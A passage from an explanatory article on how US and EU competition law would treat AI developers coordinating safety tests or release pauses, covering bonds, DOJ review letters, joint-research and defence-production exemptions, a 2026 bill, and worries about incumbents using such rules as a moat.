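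**A bond.** Each company could pay money to a neutral holder and lose it if it broke the agreement. With the payoffs (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1), monthly weight d and detection lag L of the earlier model, the smallest bond that deters cheating is

B = [T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L − R] / [(1 − d) × d^L].

At d = 0.9, a detection lag of seven months requires a bond of about 1.8, which is less than one month's earnings under restraint. A lag of 12 months requires a bond of about 31, or more than ten months' earnings. A small bond can therefore make up for slightly slow detection, but using a bond in place of good monitoring is expensive.

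A joint bond would also be clear evidence of an agreement, and a court won't enforce an illegal contract. Even in a lawful contract, American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment far larger than the likely harm from a breach. Alder could avoid most of the antitrust risk by posting a bond alone. It might promise to forfeit $500 million to a charity if METR found that it broke its own 14-day rule. Birch could then decide independently whether to do the same.

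Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter on whether it would sue. The department can reply that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that AI companies haven't asked because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before. Even after a favourable letter, states and customers can still sue, and the department can change its mind. The process often takes months, which is too slow for a newly discovered danger but acceptable for a standing agreement about tests.

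**Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies notify both agencies of a joint research venture. Courts then judge the venture by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, which would be $240 million instead of $720 million in the earlier example. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause probably wouldn't, because the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product or allocate markets. Felstead would amend the law to allow time-limited, reviewable delays that respond to a specific danger. Just Security points out that the notification process suits formal contracts better than researchers who need to call a rival the same day.

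Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for national defence. Members have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials attend the meetings. In 2020, the government used section 708 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

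This route needs no new legislation, and Trump has already brought six AI companies together for the White House accord. Legal 500 notes that he gave them no immunity then, though several were defendants in the class action. To use this route, he would first have to accept that holding back AI models can help national defence. He might accept this for a limited release that keeps hacking tools from China, but it is hard to imagine him doing so for a general slowdown, which he has rejected.

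Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would exempt companies from competition law when they share information, help one another or coordinate delays to deal with six kinds of risk. These include help with making biological weapons, a large loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. For example, several developers could jointly give the government 90 days to test their models before release, instead of the 30 that a recent executive order asks for. Today, each might fear that its rivals would release first if it waited that long.

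The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce these risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that made the risks worse. The strictest condition may be that reducing risk must be the companies' "exclusive purpose". If a plaintiff found an email from Alder's finance director praising the savings from a slower race, Alder could lose its protection. People who helped shape the bill wrote the Just Security article, so their confidence that nobody could abuse the bill deserves some caution.

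The bill would permit a joint delay but would not require any company to join one, and a company that joined could leave unless it had signed a contract. A similar exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks became law in December 2015, about 20 months after the agencies issued guidance on the subject.

If Congress passed a statute imposing the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, the companies could comply without conspiring. A government agency could demand records and punish violations, so Alder wouldn't have to rely on its own threat to race. The statute would not bind Moonshot's work in China, although Congress could make compliance a condition of selling in the United States.

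The joint research law is already good enough for developers to divide safety tests among themselves, and clear guidelines would make it better. An exemption from competition law suits a short delay in response to a particular danger. A longer delay needs a statute, because a company can leave a voluntary agreement if it finds the delay too costly.

### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Ferguson described regulation combined with an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that large companies want to keep smaller ones out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the same objection to Amodei's proposal. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology.

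A joint pause by itself helps competitors that don't take part. If Alder and Birch stop and Cohere doesn't, Cohere has time to catch up. The danger to competition comes from the conditions for restarting or releasing a model, if Alder and Birch write tests that suit their own products or charge newcomers heavily for access. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep a plastic competitor out of its model building code. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them.

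There is also a simpler worry, that the companies would benefit financially from slowing down together. Each spends billions on every new model, so they would all save money if none of them had to build the next one so soon, and they could keep charging the same subscription fees for slower progress. An ordinary cartel works the same way, and the companies would save this money even if their concern for safety were sincere.

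Supporters of the bill reply that it would protect small developers as well as large ones and would not protect coordination outside its safety purposes. That answers part of the objection. A better exemption would also expire unless Congress renewed it, apply any delay only to models above a set capability level, and require the companies to offer shared tests to newcomers on equal terms. Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules would still apply if the companies chose the threshold, which is another reason to prefer a statute.

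### How European law differs

The EU's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of its treaty, expressly covers those that limit "technical development". It also covers concerted practices, in which rivals knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. One meeting at which they exchange sensitive plans can be enough. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

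European law is in theory more flexible about justification, because companies can try to defend any agreement. They would have to show that the agreement improved products or promoted technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed only indispensable restrictions, and left substantial competition in place. Nearly every leading developer would have to join a pause, which makes the last condition very hard to meet. European courts sometimes also allow rules that serve a legitimate public aim, but in 2023 the EU's top court refused to extend this exception to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

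Special EU rules protect some joint research, but they generally cover competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and they don't protect most limits on output. The Commission can give companies informal guidance on new questions, somewhat like an American review letter.

An American exemption wouldn't protect a pause from EU competition law if it affected European customers. Alder and Birch could comply with the July bill, delay a model worldwide, and still face a case from the European Commission. They could ask the Commission for guidance first, or the EU could require the same delay by law. The EU's AI Act already makes developers of the most capable general models test them and reduce serious risks, so European legislators could build on it.
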